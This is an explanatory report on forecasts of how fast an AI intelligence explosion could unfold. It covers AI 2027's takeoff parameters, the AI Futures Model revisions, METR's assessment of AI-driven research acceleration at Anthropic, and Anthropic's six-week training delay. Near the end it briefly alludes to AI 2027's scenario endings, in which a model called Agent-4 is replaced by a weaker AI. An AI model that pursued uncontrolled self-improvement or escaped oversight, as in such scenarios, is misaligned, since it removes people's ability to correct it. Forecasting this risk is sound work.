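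The figure of 4 is itself uncertain, because Kokotajlo and Lifland derived it from their guess that people would need 5 years to get from a median researcher to an SAR. Those 5 years would increase the total from 10 years of research to 15, which is about 0.6 of a doubling. They attributed a fivefold speedup, or 2.3 doublings, to that increase, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is about 4. If they had guessed 10 years, the figure would have been 2.3.

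The forecast's later milestones imply values of r below 4. Between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), accumulated research grows from 15 years to 34 while the multiplier grows tenfold, so r is about 2.8. Between SIAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI), r is about 1.6. The one-year takeoff therefore uses values both above and below Davidson's older estimate, and the forecast could still hold if an r of 4 were refuted.

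Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high r by arguing that the usual data leave out new capabilities. Davidson mostly measured efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing power the 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025, which could be a far larger number, or infinite. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but they think this increase is too small.

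They are right about what needs measuring. A company in the middle of a takeoff would use better algorithms to build a more capable AI on the same chips, and would care much less about building last year's AI more cheaply. The argument supports a higher r, but it doesn't support any particular number. If an old algorithm could never match a new one, the ratio is infinite, and a forecast can't use an infinite r. A new ability matters here only as far as it helps with AI research, and superhuman chess helps very little. Some gains also appear only when a model is trained with more computing power, which a takeoff on fixed chips would not have.

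Davidson's estimate of 2 dates from around the time of his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy. The report put the median time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them at three years, with investment growing throughout. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that it also gave a 65% chance that software progress would speed itself up after AI takes over all AI research. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a later analysis by Davidson and Houlden, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years' worth in that time.

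To relate those odds to AI 2027, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A million-fold gain in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of the top experts into 30 million that are well past the SIAR standard. At recent rates, that gain would take perhaps five or six years, so the chance of achieving it within a year would be somewhere between 20% and 60%. Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and put little faith in its specific numbers. Still, under their model a takeoff like AI 2027's is quite possible, though not the default outcome.

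### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this calculation eight months after AI 2027 came out. It simulates the research process, including growth in computing power, instead of using estimates of how long the work would take humans alone. Takeoff now starts with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder (SC), which also had to be much faster and more numerous than the company's human coders.

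The new model treats coding and research taste separately. By Lifland's recollection on AXRP, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because the company would still have to choose which experiments to run on its limited chips. An AI with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same computing power. Taste also has more room to grow, so a very fast takeoff would have to come mainly from taste.

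In the median case, taste alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Making software ten times as efficient requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research, but the better taste of the resulting AIs raises the pace of research only about 1.8 times. Because the research required grows faster than the pace of research, each doubling of the multiplier takes 1.2 times as long as the last, compared with about 0.7 times in the AI 2027 model. In the older terms, r has fallen to about 0.8.

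Most of this change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old forecast implied a rate without estimating one. For the new model, the team combined data on how quickly AIs had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields with survey answers about the gap between median and top researchers. This is better evidence than a rate inferred from a guess, and it contradicted the forecasters' earlier view. The estimate still assumes that research taste will improve much as other skills did, and Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied this publicly.

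Results vary widely around the median. With Lifland's settings, taste alone shortens successive doublings in 38% of simulations, and in 17% it shortens them at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Growing computing power and better coding also speed up progress, so the new model gives a 38% chance (coincidentally the same figure) that going from SC to ASI is as fast as the old median. Extremely slow takeoffs are less likely in the new model, because new chips keep progress going when software stalls.

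AI 2027 assumed a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, so a fair comparison uses only simulations that reach SC that early. In 35% of these, doublings shorten more sharply than in the old model, about twice the share in the full set. If AI reaches the first milestone quickly, each gain in ability probably took little research, and later gains should come more easily too. Kokotajlo is less sure that an early SC means a faster takeoff, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips in place, which might make it extremely fast.

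Lifland gives a 30% chance that going from AC to ASI takes less than a year, compared with the model's 26%, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years, compared with 43%. His odds are higher mainly because the model leaves out AIs that design chips, build factories and automate the wider economy. In the later AXRP interview, he put his median at two years. These figures start from AC, which comes before the SC milestone that AI 2027 starts from, so the increase from one year to two overstates how much his view has changed.

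Kokotajlo also adjusts the model's results towards faster takeoffs, though he trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. In December 2025 he expected little evidence on takeoff speed to emerge over the following year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the value of any one input.

The AI Futures Project revised the model again in 2026. The simulation now includes the training needed to put a software improvement to use, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Two other changes push toward a faster takeoff, both prompted by a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, and he raised his estimate of the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold.

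## How measured AI progress compares with the forecast

AI 2027 set dates for benchmark scores, revenue and research speed, so its authors could later grade their predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used newer data to raise that estimate to about 75%. They scored each prediction 1 if progress was on schedule and 0.5 if it was half as fast, then averaged by category. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the original data, but they trusted that method less.

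Some measures, including coding benchmarks, rose more slowly than AI 2027 forecast. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also accurate.

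Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would last about two years, from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This is a rough way to forecast takeoff, because valuations and bug-fixing scores in 2025 have little to do with how long a superhuman AI researcher would need to build something better. The graded measure that matters most for takeoff is how much AI speeds up software research, and it was behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had first assumed for the start of the story.

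### The expected start of takeoff

The scenario took its date for the superhuman coder (SC) from a separate supplement, which relied partly on a measure called the time horizon. To find it, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled humans on tasks and works out the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, here 80%. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of how the supplement extrapolated the time horizon.

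The forecasters put roughly 40% of their weight on a curve in which the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Those doubling times add up to a finite total:

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in mid-2026. titotal also complained that the forecasters fixed the 10% without allowing for uncertainty and gave weak reasons for choosing this curve over other accelerating ones.

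Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors, accepted parts of it and promised changes, though he still disagreed about method. He agreed to drop an argument that companies were releasing models sooner after training, which titotal had shown suggested slower growth, if anything. A revised model let the 10% vary. The team also admitted that a time-horizon graph it had shared contained an error. Real time horizons have grown 1.04 times as fast as a correct central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one on the graph.

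The critique was about when takeoff starts, but part of it also applies to takeoff itself. When r is above 1, research speed also doubles faster and faster, so any number of doublings fits into the same finite period. Such a curve may be a fair approximation over a short period, but it becomes harder to trust the further it extends beyond the data.

By the end of 2025, the forecasters had moved to later dates and a different milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which is less demanding than the superhuman coder (SC). Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 at publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. His new median for the AC was late 2029.

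| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that new models had kept to the fast recent trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder (AC) would need, from three years to one.

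By August the team had a method that relied less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract 1, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speedup for an AC at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028. The starting speedup of 2 is uncertain. A METR experiment had found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. The METR figures are probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

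The November forecast is for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so it isn't directly comparable with the AC dates. Kokotajlo's date is more than a year earlier than in his August forecast for the same milestone. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. AI 2027 defined SAR more strictly and predicted it for August 2027.

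### METR's study of Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

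METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

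Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is an artefact. Anthropic's progress had also been slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

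Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Unreleased internal models, however, make that reading harder to defend.

Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed. AI does best on tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, so the result may not apply to messier tasks.

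AI's share of the acceleration is harder to measure than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the matter. AI progress has sped up before without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

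Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

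Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private estimate was just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

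### From twice as fast to a software multiplier

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure is consistent with progress running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounting for 80% of the increase, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. They estimated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

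The 1.7 is not the progress multiplier used in the takeoff forecast, which covers software alone. If computing power supplies half of ordinary progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, a software multiplier of m gives

overall speedup = ½ × 1 + ½ × m

An overall speedup of 1.7 then requires m to be 2.4. The measurement is imprecise, however. If AI's share is held at 80%, the same calculation with METR's low figure of 1.3 gives a software multiplier of about 1.5, which OpenBrain has in early 2026 in the story. The high figure of 3 gives about 4.2, slightly more than OpenBrain has when it builds the superhuman coder in March 2027.

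The central figure of 2.4 falls between the scenario's 1.5 in early 2026 and its 3 in January 2027. By this simple conversion, Anthropic was roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026. Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead, so they must be converting differently, perhaps by allowing for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

Ajeya Cotra makes that allowance in estimating how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and takes the software speedup to be 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour speedup is the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because months of faster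 progress have used up the easy ideas.

A tenfold labour speedup here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work. Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji and were judging their own productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, instead used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to infer that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Contributors there were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

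These estimates are compatible, but the step from 2 to 10 comes from Cotra's model, not a measurement. Under the same squaring rule, the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 would require a labour speedup of about 25.

Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated to the SAR in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Using Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and using its staff's reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. Among runs of the team's full simulation that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the dates later. Most of these methods rely on data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The team could not say with confidence why its earlier model had been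 so wrong, and because that model gave the present situation only a 4% probability, it is not a strong guide to 2027.

### Google DeepMind's different picture

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

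A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if AI was contributing a lot but not yet speeding up the company's progress, or if things changed quickly during the autumn. An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though the company was reporting on itself in both cases. AI may have sped up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere, which would fit the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers.

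All of this evidence concerns the period before takeoff. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That gives some support to the forecast's first step, but the dispute over scarce computing power concerns much larger speedups. With ten times the labour, the formula that caps the speedup at 32 gives a speedup of about 2.8, and Cotra's formula, which has no cap, gives about 3.2. No current measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. The difference would be clear at a 250-fold speedup, but there is no SAR to observe, nor any system between SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

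The forecasts for that stretch still come from models. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In that case, it would follow an SAR built in 2027 by at most a year. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, assuming a software-driven explosion happens.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

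On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

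Postponing a training run by six weeks delays progress by only a few days if researchers can use the wait to find better algorithms and then apply them to that run. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows the research itself by replacing Agent-4 with a weaker AI.

Another of Amodei's measures comes closer to this. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which briefly keeps its newest AI from speeding up work on the next one. That wait would take up nearly a quarter of the time between Agent-4 and Agent-5 in the race ending.
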